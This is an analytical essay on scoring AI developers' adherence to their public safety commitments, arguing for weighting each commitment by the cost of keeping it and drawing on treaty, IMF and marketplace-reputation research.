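# Cost-weighted adherence scores for AI developers' breach records

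## AI developers' commitments and how their records are scored today

A cost-weighted adherence score measures how well an artificial intelligence (AI) developer has kept its safety promises, giving more weight to promises that cost more to keep. Abandoning a promise to delay a lucrative product, for example, lowers the score more than publishing a document late. Nobody appears to have published such a score for AI developers. A handful of existing scorecards weight companies' conduct in other ways or use unweighted counts.

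Adherence scores are based on commitments. A commitment is a public statement by a developer that it will do, or refrain from doing, something checkable for the sake of safety. AI developers have made many commitments since 2023, some to governments and some in their own policies.

AI developers made their first large set of voluntary commitments to the White House. Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed the eight commitments in July 2023, eight more companies followed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to "red-team" their models (deliberately attack them to find dangerous behaviour), share what they learn about risks with governments and each other, protect their model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. Model weights are the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, not the weights used in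 a score. The companies also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer detection. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the government set no penalty for breaking these commitments and created no mechanism to monitor them.

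The second batch of commitments came in May 2024, when the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including several that had made no promises to the White House, such as Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu AI. The central promise was to publish a safety framework that states which capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. The deadline was 10 February 2025, according to the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit. Four more companies have joined since, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The overview's December 2025 version lists twelve companies with published frameworks.

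AI developers also make commitments in their safety frameworks, and these are often the weightier ones. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The frameworks typically set out danger thresholds, the safeguards required once a model passes one, and in some cases a commitment to pause if the safeguards are not ready. They are also gaining some legal force. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that a California law, SB-53, requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, although what would count as a violation is still legally unclear.

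### From promises to a score

At the time of the Seoul summit, hardly anybody was checking whether AI companies kept their commitments. The Effective Altruism Forum post *new voluntary commitments ai seoul summit* welcomed the summit's pledges but complained that people paid almost no attention to what the companies' existing policies said or whether the companies followed them.

An answer starts with a breach record, which is the list of a developer's commitments with the outcome of each. Despite its name, the record includes the promises that the developer kept. An adherence score reduces that list to a number from 0 to 100%. The simplest version is unweighted:

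adherence score = commitments kept ÷ commitments scored

A developer that kept 12 of 16 scored commitments gets 75%. A commitment's weight is its share of the total score. This formula gives every commitment the same weight, so each of the 16 is worth 6.25 percentage points, regardless of what the company must do to keep it.

Before using the formula, a scorer must decide what counts as keeping a loosely worded promise and where one commitment ends and the next begins. A promise split into five parts carries five times the weight of one left whole. The White House scores illustrate both decisions.

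### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues describe their study of all 16 signatories as the first comprehensive analysis of how companies acted on these commitments. The study is the closest thing in print to a set of breach records for the industry.

They first split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question about an excerpt from the White House text. The commitment on public reporting became seven questions, and the one on third-party reporting became two: whether the company offers bounties, contests or prizes for finding weaknesses in its AI systems, and whether its existing programme for rewarding reports of software bugs covers those systems.

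They then collected each company's blog posts, technical papers, model documentation and policies, and ran an automated web search on each indicator for each company to find material they had missed. They accepted only what the companies had chosen to disclose by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model as of that date.

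Two authors separately judged all 480 pairs of company and indicator (16 companies, 30 indicators), giving a source and a quotation for each judgement. They differed on about a quarter of the pairs, which the whole group then discussed. A company's score is its total points divided by 30.

The 16 companies averaged 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic at 80.0%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for those that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra time explains this difference, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. They suggest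 that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the score partly reflects how little some companies had to change.

Wang and colleagues' averages vary widely between commitments, which the overall figure does not show. The third column, calculated by simple arithmetic, gives each commitment's weight in a company's total.

| Commitment | Indicators | Share of the score | Average of the 16 companies |
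|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 10% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 13% | 53% |
| Model-weight security | 3 | 10% | 23% |
| Third-party reporting | 2 | 7% | 34% |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 13% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 23% | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 13% | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 10% | 35% |

The number of indicators for each commitment followed from its wording, so commitments that the White House spelled out in more separate phrases make up more of the score. As a result, public reporting counts more than three times as much as third-party reporting, although nobody decided that it should. Weighting the eight commitments equally would lower the average to 49%. The high figure for watermarking also calls for caution, since many of the companies with full marks make no audio or image models.

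The 30 indicators count very different undertakings equally. All 16 companies got the point for reporting their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues say market forces clearly encourage anyway. A programme for detecting insider threats, meaning employees or contractors who might steal or leak a model, is also worth one point, and almost no company got it.

The paper's tallies are inconsistent in places, and the largest discrepancy concerns Palantir. The text lists it among eleven companies that scored zero for model-weight security, and the abstract gives an average of 17% for that commitment. The detailed table credits Palantir with all three indicators, which raises the average to 23% and Palantir's own total from 36.7% to 47%. The overall mean of 53.3% is consistent with the table, though the abstract of the conference version, by Wang and colleagues, gives 54%. The discrepancy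 has little effect on the industry average, but it shows that three yes-or-no judgements can change a single company's score by about 10 percentage points.

A more serious limitation is that a zero can mean either that a promise was broken or that it was kept but not publicly documented. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found too little public evidence. But apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof of what they did, and for the security of model weights they have good reasons not to. A company with excellent security scores zero on that commitment if it publishes nothing about it. Nobody outside the companies can know how many zeros are of each kind, and a reader who treats 100% minus the score as a breach rate will overstate the breaches. The scores can also hide breaches, because where a commitment was vague, the scorers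 credited constructive steps even if the company was also acting against the commitment elsewhere.

The evidence also stops at the end of 2024, 21 months ago, and the flagship models it covers are several generations old. The study is still valuable as a worked example, with every judgement published for others to rescore, but it does not show which company is the most reliable in October 2026.

### How other scorecards set their weights

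More recent assessments are broader, and most do more than count breaches. They also move from measuring strict adherence towards grading safety in general.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most current scorecard, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. Its Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts read the evidence, and each gives letter grades for the domains in their field. The institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decides which matter most. The institute then averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, and averages the six domain grades to get the overall grade. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

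Each domain counts for one sixth of the overall grade, whether it contains four indicators (as safety frameworks does) or ten (as information sharing does), but reviewers decide how to weigh the indicators within it. The indicator that deals most directly with kept promises concerns the Seoul commitments and is one of the ten under information sharing. A reviewer who weighed those ten equally would give it one sixtieth of the overall grade, or about 1.7%. Reviewers can also mark a company down for broken promises under other headings, and some evidently did, but they decide how heavily, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The institute acknowledges the tension between expert discretion and consistency. Like Wang and colleagues, it is also limited by company secrecy, and it does not try to grade companies' spending on protecting model weights because they so rarely disclose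 it.

Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, instead set their criteria, scale and weights in advance. They scored twelve safety frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria, and weighted each criterion by how important they judged it to be for effective risk management. The criteria fall into four dimensions (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance), and each dimension counts for a quarter of the total. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The standard is deliberately demanding because it comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices.

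These are real weights that anyone can inspect, but they apply only to the text of a company's framework. A framework earns points for what it commits the company to, with more for firm wording than for "we may consider", and follow-through does not affect the score. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a model card (the customary document on a model's tests and limits) although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. They acknowledge that their method may overrate a company with detailed commitments and poor follow-through. The scores also become outdated when a company rewrites its policy. Anthropic's score is based on version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, which it has since replaced with version 3.

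AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, grades what AI companies do about extreme risks. Stein-Perlman (2025) weights the criteria and the categories that contain them by their current importance for safety and by how much signal they provide, and he calls the weights "largely judgment calls". He wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post announcing the current version, that he did not feel great about the numbers and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. The site also has a page listing the companies' commitments, which would be a natural basis for a breach record, but according to its announcement, the page is not connected to the scorecard. The project seems to have become less active. The Future of Life Institute gives 15 September 2025 as the date of the project's latest update.

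A comparison by Stelling and colleagues shows how much these choices matter. On their criteria, Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The first scorecard assessed written policy and the second a wider range of conduct, so neither result refutes the other, but a reader couldn't tell that from the percentages alone.

Of these efforts, The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker comes closest to testing only whether companies kept their word, because it starts from a single dated promise. It gave letter grades to the sixteen original signatories just after the February 2025 deadline. By its count, ten of them had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was a B-, for Anthropic. These figures imply that the grades measure more than adherence, since the six companies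 outside those ten had apparently done all they promised and none of them got an A. The Midas Project also criticised the risk thresholds in the published policies as vague and incomplete. In its announcement, it gave no rule for weighting the components against one another. The published results date from early 2025, and some of the companies have since rewritten their frameworks.

The Future of Life Institute leaves the weights within a domain to its reviewers, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch weight by judged importance, and Wang and colleagues count indicators. None of them weights a commitment by what it costs the developer to keep it. The Midas Project may have considered cost when it set its grades, but nothing in its announcement suggests so. Important commitments are sometimes also the costly ones, and weighting by importance may then produce much the same scores as weighting by cost. But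 importance and cost can also differ greatly, since a bug bounty may prevent a good deal of harm for very little money.

The omission matters more if companies break promises systematically rather than at random, and recent news suggests they do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported on the Summer 2026 index, whose findings include weakened or voided pledges to pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. A pause is probably among the most expensive things a developer can promise.

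Suppose two developers have made the same ten commitments. The first publishes its safety framework three weeks late but keeps its other nine commitments. The second abandons its promise to stop training a dangerous model until safeguards are ready once a competitor pulls ahead, but keeps the other nine. Both score 90% on the unweighted formula. Most people would trust the second developer less, but the scores don't show how much less or why.

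## What a cost-weighted score measures, and when a costly breach should count for more

There are at least three reasons to think worse of the developer that abandons its pause than of the one that publishes late. It has escaped nearly all the sacrifice it promised. It has shown that it gives way when a promise becomes expensive. And it may have put other people in danger. A scorer could try to measure any of these, but each calls for different weights, and the resulting scores can rank the same developers differently.

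### Sacrifice, cost tolerance and harm

The share of promised sacrifice that a developer has borne is the easiest to define. The scorer adds up what each commitment costs to keep, compared with what the developer would otherwise have done, and calculates how much of that total the developer paid. Suppose each developer made nine commitments costing $100,000 apiece and a tenth, to pause, costing $100 million. The one that published late has borne 99.9% of the $100.9 million, and the one that abandoned its pause has borne 0.9%. This kind of score measures past conduct and requires no theory of why a developer acted as it did.

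Cost tolerance is the cost at which a developer becomes as likely to break a commitment as to keep it. It is a trait of the developer that observers have to infer from the pattern of kept and broken commitments, usually to predict what the developer will do next. Cost tolerance is roughly what people mean when they ask about a company's character, or whether they can trust it.

The harm a breach causes depends on how it affects other people, not on how much the developer saved. Warning other companies about a newly discovered flaw might take a few hours of staff time, while failing to warn them could be disastrous. A developer could also break a promise to delay a model because the delay would be very expensive, and the model could turn out to be harmless.

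### Why a clean record can mean little

The main argument for weighting by cost is that a score should reflect a developer's cost tolerance, meaning how much it will give up to keep a promise. Even an unreliable developer keeps its cheap promises, because it would gain little by breaking them. A long record of keeping such promises is therefore weak evidence of reliability. People who consult a score mostly want to know how the developer will behave when a lot of money is at stake, so expensive commitments should make up most of the score.

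Political scientists had a similar argument about treaties in the 1990s. Scholars of the "managerial school" had found that states generally comply with international agreements although hardly anyone enforces them. They concluded that most breaches come from ambiguous wording, limited capacity or events outside a government's control, and that negotiation and practical help work better than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but rejected the conclusion, arguing that most treaties require states to do little more than they would have done anyway.

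They compare the managerial scholars to a school board member who counts the mistakes at orchestra concerts. She finds that orchestras with far fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes than the others, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. States similarly choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating ones they expect to violate.

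Downs and colleagues call the missing variable the depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. For a treaty on tariffs or pollution, depth is the required reduction from the level that would exist without the treaty. Nobody can observe that level, so they suggest using the level at signing or extending the earlier trend, and they admit that both estimates are crude. Depth is close to the cost of keeping a commitment, but it measures the change in behaviour rather than what that change costs.

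A simple model shows why the depth of an agreement should matter. Two states each charge tariffs of 100%, and each would gain by cheating on an agreement to lower them. If they agree to a 5% cut, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. With Downs and colleagues' numbers, even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

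Their historical cases mostly fit the argument. The SALT II arms treaty allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%, and most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. They concede that some later arms treaties required much more of states without enforcement provisions. START, for example, cut warheads by 40%. But they doubt that such treaties are fair tests, because the Soviet system whose behaviour serves as the baseline no longer existed.

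In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs (1998) describes a review in which he and his colleagues scored 50 environmental agreements signed by the United States for depth and for strength of enforcement. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten specified sanctions, fines or enforcement under domestic law. The correlation between depth and enforcement was 0.74, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. States tended to attach stronger penalties to agreements that changed their behaviour more, as one would expect if they thought those agreements were more tempting to break.

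This figure relates depth to enforcement and does not measure compliance directly. Downs measured depth as the change in behaviour between signing and the latest published reports, a measure he calls "admittedly crude". It would rate a demanding treaty as shallow if everyone ignored it, and it would count changes that would have happened anyway as depth.

The theory is still relevant to AI developers, whose promises to the White House carried no penalties. If the theory is right, such promises will tend to be either undemanding or fragile. The capability reports for which all 16 companies got the point look undemanding.

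### Do harder promises fail more often?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has more direct evidence. When it lends to a government, it often attaches structural conditions, such as passing a banking law or auditing the civil service. *Structural Conditionality*, by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, graded the conditions in 43 lending programmes, approved between 1999 and 2003, by how much lasting change each would bring. The office had picked 30 of the countries at random and the other 13 from a stratified sample.

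Writing a plan or drafting a bill counted as having little or no depth. One-off measures, such as publishing a budget or changing a controlled price, had limited depth, and passing a law or privatising a company usually had high depth. The evaluators left out conditions that a government must meet before it gets the money, since governments meet those almost by definition. That left 906 conditions.

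Governments met 53% of the 409 conditions with little or no depth on time, 56% of the 453 with limited depth, and 32% of the 44 with high depth. The lower rate for high-depth conditions is what we would expect if the argument for cost weighting is right. But there were only 44 of these conditions, and if they were independent of one another, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. The evaluators were surprised by how little the two lower grades differed and by how poor compliance was overall. Governments missed almost half of the conditions that required little more than a document, which is evidence against the assumption that easy promises are nearly always kept. They eventually met about half of all missed conditions, late or in part.

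A later paper by the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, on programmes from 2008 to 2019, found that implementation was strong but that the conditions had relatively low depth on average. Downs and colleagues would have expected that combination, but it does not prove that the easier conditions produced the better record.

The differences are larger at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which usually gives a state several orders in the same judgment. *The Price of Justice* (Haglund and Parente, 2025) quotes rates published by Pérez-Liñán and two co-authors in 2023. States complied with 64.2% of orders to compensate victims, 29.8% of orders to prevent a repetition, 17% of orders to provide rehabilitation and 10.7% of orders to prosecute those responsible. Hillebrecht's older count has the same broad pattern, with 55% for payments, 23% for preventing a repetition and 14% for holding people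 accountable. These rates come from sizeable collections of orders. For instance, Pérez-Liñán, Schenoni and colleagues (2019) analysed 1,782 measures from 238 cases when they first proposed their method.

Money clearly isn't what makes these orders hard to obey. States obey compensation orders most often, even though the court's awards often exceed a million dollars per case. Prosecuting a few soldiers costs a government little money but may lose it a great deal of political support. A scorer who counted only dollars would probably still rank compensation as the most expensive order.

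Haglund and Parente avoid this problem by comparing payments only with other payments. They followed 407 orders for states to pay damages. States eventually paid 62.7% of these in full, taking between two months and 21 years. They report that states took longer to pay larger awards, which supports the idea that cost matters even among promises of the same type.

States also took longer when there were many victims or when the public had little sympathy for them. Ecuador paid more than $460,000 within about a year to the family of a schoolgirl whom a school official had sexually abused. But more than two years after another judgment, it still owed part of a smaller award, $110,000, to four foreigners whom police had arrested in a drugs operation.

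All these rates are averages across reliable and unreliable governments. They support the claim that compliance falls when promises become hard enough, but they don't show that unreliable governments in particular keep their easy promises.

### Small sales and one large fraud

The evidence about individual cheats in online marketplaces is better. At the time of the research, eBay counted a buyer's rating the same whether the sale was for $1 or $1,000. Kerr (2007), in *Toward Secure Trust and Reputation Systems for Electronic Marketplaces*, calls this the value imbalance problem and credits Dellarocas with identifying it. In Kerr's example, a seller completes five honest sales of $1 each, then takes $1,000 from a sixth buyer and delivers nothing. The seller still has 83.3% positive feedback. Weighting by value would reduce this to 0.5%, since the seller delivered only $5 of the $1,005 worth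 of goods sold.

*Bazaar*, by Post, Shah and Mislove, describes a real eBay seller of this kind, who made more money from two frauds than from hundreds of honest sales. It proposes a system that adds up the value of past successful sales linking a buyer and seller, either directly or through other traders, and flags any new sale that exceeds the total. Small honest sales then justify trust only for small sums. Someone could use an AI developer's record similarly, treating a history of keeping promises that cost little as grounds for believing only the next promise that costs little.

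AI developers can use a strategy similar to the sellers'. A company can raise its unweighted score by making and keeping promises that cost it almost nothing, but these promises barely affect a score weighted by cost.

But the comparison with sellers overstates the case for cost weighting. When a seller takes payment and sends nothing, the price is roughly both what the seller gains and what the buyer loses, so weighting by price reflects both temptation and harm. For an AI developer, the amount saved by a breach may differ greatly from the harm it causes.

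### Two hypothetical developers

The argument so far is mostly about kept promises and doesn't necessarily apply to broken ones. If even unreliable developers keep most of their easy promises, breaking one is unusual and so can be strong evidence.

Consider two invented developers, one reliable and one an opportunist. Each keeps a promise that costs c dollars with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(t − log10 c) ÷ 0.5))

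Here log10 c is the cost expressed as a power of ten, so it is 5 for $100,000 and 8 for $100 million. The developer's cost tolerance, t, is on the same scale. When log10 c equals t, the developer keeps the promise half the time. The 0.5 sets how quickly that probability falls as the cost rises. The reliable developer has a t of 9, or $1 billion, and the opportunist has a t of 6, or $1 million. All these numbers are illustrative.

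An observer who doesn't know which developer is which can compare how likely each was to produce the outcome they saw. The reliable developer keeps a $100,000 promise 99.97% of the time and the opportunist 88.1% of the time. A kept promise of that size therefore favours "reliable" by 99.97 ÷ 88.1, or about 1.13 to 1, which is almost no evidence. The table gives the same calculation for the other outcomes. Its last column adds an assumption about lapses, explained below.

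| Promise and outcome | Probability, reliable | Probability, opportunist | Strength of evidence | With 5% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000, kept | 99.97% | 88.1% | 1.13 to 1 for reliable | 1.13 to 1 |
| $100,000, broken | 0.03% | 11.9% | 355 to 1 for opportunist | 3.2 to 1 |
| $100 million, kept | 88.1% | 1.8% | 49 to 1 for reliable | 49 to 1 |
| $100 million, broken | 11.9% | 98.2% | 8 to 1 for opportunist | 6.0 to 1 |

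Keeping the expensive promise is far stronger evidence of reliability than keeping the cheap one, as the argument implies. But on these numbers, breaking the cheap promise is much stronger evidence of opportunism than breaking the expensive one. Breaking the $100,000 promise favours "opportunist" by 355 to 1, while breaking the $100 million promise favours it by only about 8 to 1, because the reliable developer also breaks the expensive promise about an eighth of the time.

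The expensive promise is still the better test overall. An observer who starts with even odds and guesses "reliable" after a kept promise and "opportunist" after a broken one will be right 56% of the time with the cheap promise and 93% with the expensive one. Breaking the cheap promise is strong evidence of opportunism, but even the opportunist usually keeps it.

The figure of 355 also depends on the formula's implication that the reliable developer breaks a $100,000 promise about once in 3,000 times. This is implausible, because few organisations can be that careful. Staff miss deadlines, or leave without telling anyone what the company had promised. The probability of such a lapse, or breach through oversight, does not depend on cost.

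Now suppose that both developers break 5% of their promises through lapses and follow the formula for the rest. The reliable developer breaks 5.03% of its $100,000 promises and the opportunist 16.3%, so a breach of one favours "opportunist" by only 3.2 to 1. For the $100 million promise, the rates are 16.3% and 98.3%, or 6.0 to 1, so the costly breach is now the stronger evidence. For these two developers, the order reverses at a lapse rate of about 1.8%.

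Lapses matter even more for the weights. A weight sets the difference in score between keeping a promise and breaking it, so it should reflect how far apart the two outcomes leave the observer's beliefs. Multiplying the two ratios for each promise measures this. Without lapses, the product is about 400 for both promises, so they deserve equal weight and the unweighted score is right. With 5% lapses, the products are about 3.7 for the cheap promise and 295 for the expensive one. Since a score adds points while independent evidence multiplies, the weights should be proportional to the logarithms of these products. This gives the expensive promise about 4.4 times the weight of the cheap one, far less than the thousandfold difference in cost.

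### Are cheap breaches mostly lapses?

A costly breach should therefore count for more as evidence of character only if low-cost breaches are mostly lapses, at least among reliable developers. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI companies.

The managerial school's work suggests that breaches of easy promises might be lapses, since its members attribute most treaty violations to causes other than deliberate defiance. The IMF figures are also consistent with this. Governments missed 47% of the conditions with little or no depth and 44% of those with limited depth, and lapses would produce a failure rate that barely changes with difficulty. However, some of those failures probably reflect weak administration more than oversight, and AI companies have more capable staff and fewer promises to track than many borrowing governments. The case for cost weighting thus combines Downs and colleagues'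 explanation of why promises are kept with the opposing managerial school's explanation of why they are broken.

Downs doubts that the two kinds of breach are so easy to separate. Governments can plead ambiguity to cover for a violation, and negotiators sometimes create that ambiguity on purpose. Lack of administrative capacity is also partly a choice. He notes that politicians and business executives often find more capacity for oversight after a scandal. An AI developer that keeps forgetting promises that would cost little to keep may likewise have decided not to pay anyone to track them.

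If so, unreliable developers will lapse more often than reliable ones, and a cheap breach becomes strong evidence again. In the example, suppose the reliable developer lapses on 2% of its promises and the opportunist on 10%. With this small change in the assumptions, breaking the $100,000 promise is again the stronger evidence, favouring "opportunist" by about 10 to 1, compared with about 7 to 1 for breaking the $100 million promise.

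A scorer therefore needs to look at how each low-cost breach came about. How the developer responds when someone points out the breach is a useful clue. Downs reasons that if treaty problems were innocent, states would be keen to fix them once they came to light, and could usually do so fairly easily. The same should be true of a company that has missed a deadline by accident.

xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card broke what looks like a fairly cheap promise, at least compared with delaying the model. If the company forgot, the breach deserves little weight. If it decided that the promise wasn't worth even that much trouble, the breach could be worse evidence about its character than abandoning a $100 million pause.

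### Other reasons to weight by cost

For a scorer who wants to measure harm, cost is a reasonable stand-in only if the commitments that cost most to keep are also the most dangerous to break. That may be true of pauses, since a developer has most to lose by holding back its most powerful model, but it isn't true of warnings about newly discovered flaws. Weighting by expected harm directly would be simpler, and it is closer to what SaferAI and AI Lab Watch already do when they weight by importance.

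Deterrence is a more convincing reason to penalise costly breaches heavily, and it doesn't depend on what a breach reveals about character. Downs argues that the penalty needed to prevent a violation depends on what the violator would gain. Stopping a government from saving $20 million by polluting takes a larger penalty than stopping it from saving $2 million. The victims' losses don't affect the size of the penalty needed. If a bad score costs an AI developer customers, staff or political goodwill, weights that rise with cost put the largest penalty where the temptation is greatest. But losing even the whole score probably wouldn't cost a developer anything close to $100 million.

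A measure of promised sacrifice has a simpler justification, because its weights follow from what it measures. A developer that doesn't carry out a $100 million pause has failed to bear $100 million of cost, even if it simply forgot. One could defend the measure as fair, since a company that spends money to keep its promises is at a disadvantage against rivals that made the same promises and didn't spend the money. But the measure gives less credit to a developer that finds a cheaper way to keep the same promise. It also depends heavily on the cost estimates. If the pause in the ten-commitment example cost $10 million instead of $100 million, the developer that abandoned it would score 8.3% instead of 0.9% for the same conduct.

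## What it costs to keep a commitment and how well the cost can be known

The cost of keeping a commitment is what the developer gives up by honouring it, compared with what it would otherwise have done. A promise to do what it would have done anyway therefore costs nothing to keep. For example, if a developer would have published its models' test results to win customers, keeping a promise to publish them has no cost, however many hours its staff spend on the document.

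When a developer breaks a commitment, the relevant cost is what full compliance would have cost, not what the developer spent. Downs and colleagues likewise measure a treaty's depth by what the treaty requires, because that is the standard for judging compliance.

Taken literally, the definition gives the least credit to the most conscientious developers. If a company's founders would refuse to sell a dangerous model even without having promised to, their promise costs nothing. It seems better to compare keeping a commitment with what the company would have done for the good of its business alone, and the estimates below do so. The scorer then doesn't have to guess at the founders' motives, but still has to work out the best course for the business, which is hard.

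### Which cost?

Even with a fixed baseline, a scorer must choose which cost to measure, and the choice can change which of two commitments looks more expensive. For example, a hypothetical developer promises at the start of 2025 to set aside some computing power for safety research that year and to hold back its 2026 model for a month of extra tests. Its revenue is $1 billion in 2025 and $10 billion in 2026.

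| Measure of cost | Computing power | Month's delay | More expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected when promised | $60 million | $20 million | Computing power |
| Gross cost when due | $50 million | $150 million | Delay |
| Net cost when due | $50 million | $40 million | Computing power |
| Gross cost as a share of that year's revenue | 5% | 1.5% | Computing power |

The delay turned out to be expensive because the company grew faster than it expected. Such growth is realistic, since CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that Anthropic's sales rose from $787 million in one quarter to $11.6 billion in the same quarter a year later. Over that year, a promise to delay a release by a week would have become far more expensive even if its wording stayed the same.

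The net cost is the cost of keeping a commitment minus what the developer gains by keeping it. In the example, the developer gains customers and avoids a lawsuit by delaying, which together are worth $110 million. Reserving computing power brings no such gain because nobody outside the company notices it.

A developer deciding whether to keep a promise will look at the net cost at that moment, so that is the right figure for inferring how much cost it will tolerate. The cost expected at signing is more useful for spotting companies that choose promises they expect to be easy to keep. Net costs are hard to estimate because reputational gains depend on who is watching. For example, a scorecard that customers took seriously would lower the net cost of keeping promises. Legal penalties are easier to include. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation could outweigh the cost of publishing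 a document on time, but it is trivial compared with the cost of a delayed release.

Stating costs as a share of revenue makes companies of different sizes easier to compare, because a loss that would ruin a small developer might barely affect a large one. But revenue is a poor guide to what a company can afford when the company holds a lot of investors' money. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. An S-1 is the document a company files in the United States before first selling shares to the public.

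### A ranking in five tiers

The ordinal ranking below lists commitments from cheapest to most expensive, without giving amounts. It is a judgement about the typical gross cost to a leading developer when a commitment falls due.

| Tier | Commitment | Real example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish a model document on time | xAI's promise to share evaluation results |
| 2 | Run a bug bounty | The White House signatories' promise to reward outsiders who report flaws |
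| 3 | Give outside testers access before release | The White House signatories' promise of external red-teaming |
| 4 | Reserve computing power for safety research | OpenAI's 2023 pledge |
| 5 | Delay a release or pause training | Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause if safeguards weren't ready |

Publishing a model document is in the lowest cost tier because the developer has usually tested the model for its own purposes and only has to write up the results and have them checked. A bug bounty, in the next tier, adds prize money and staff to sort through the reports, year after year. It also offsets some of that expense, since the company learns about flaws it would have wanted to fix anyway. The two tiers could easily swap places, because a small bounty might cost less than a long document, especially one with results that put customers off.

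Outside testing takes staff time and computing power, and it exposes an unreleased model to people the company doesn't control. The larger cost is delay, because testers need time and may find a problem that takes even longer to fix. Outside testing could cost less than a generous bounty if it involves only a few days' access to a finished model, or more than a modest reservation of computing power if it delays a major release.

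Computing power is in the fourth tier because it is scarce and expensive. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue. A fifth of that capacity would have been worth about $1.8 billion over the six months. Setting it aside would have been a smaller sacrifice if some of the chips would otherwise have sat idle or been used for safety research.

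A delay or pause can affect the whole business, and a promise to wait until safeguards are ready has no upper limit on its cost. The companies' behaviour also supports ranking this kind of commitment as the most expensive. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but wants the whole industry to join in before it slows down. The Future of Life Institute describes a similar condition in Anthropic's and OpenAI's calls for an option to pause. Companies in several countries would have to stop together, and none has committed to going first. Companies would be expected to set such conditions if pausing alone were the most expensive promise, but they might also set them because they think pausing alone would do little for safety.

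The order of the top two tiers is the least certain, because holding back a minor model for a week could cost far less than reserving a fifth of a company's chips. It is much harder to imagine a pause costing less than delivering a document on time.

### OpenAI's computing pledge

The best-known commitment in the fourth tier shows how hard it is to estimate the cost of keeping a promise, even one that contains a number. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The phrase "secured to date" limited the pledge to a share of the computing power OpenAI had obtained by then, so the pledge would not grow as the company acquired more.

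The team never received anything close to that amount, according to six people familiar with its work. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the team got far less through the regular quarterly budget and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. The company did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. A later New Yorker investigation, as summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware. If that is right, OpenAI gave up an even smaller share of its computing power by value, because older chips are worth less.

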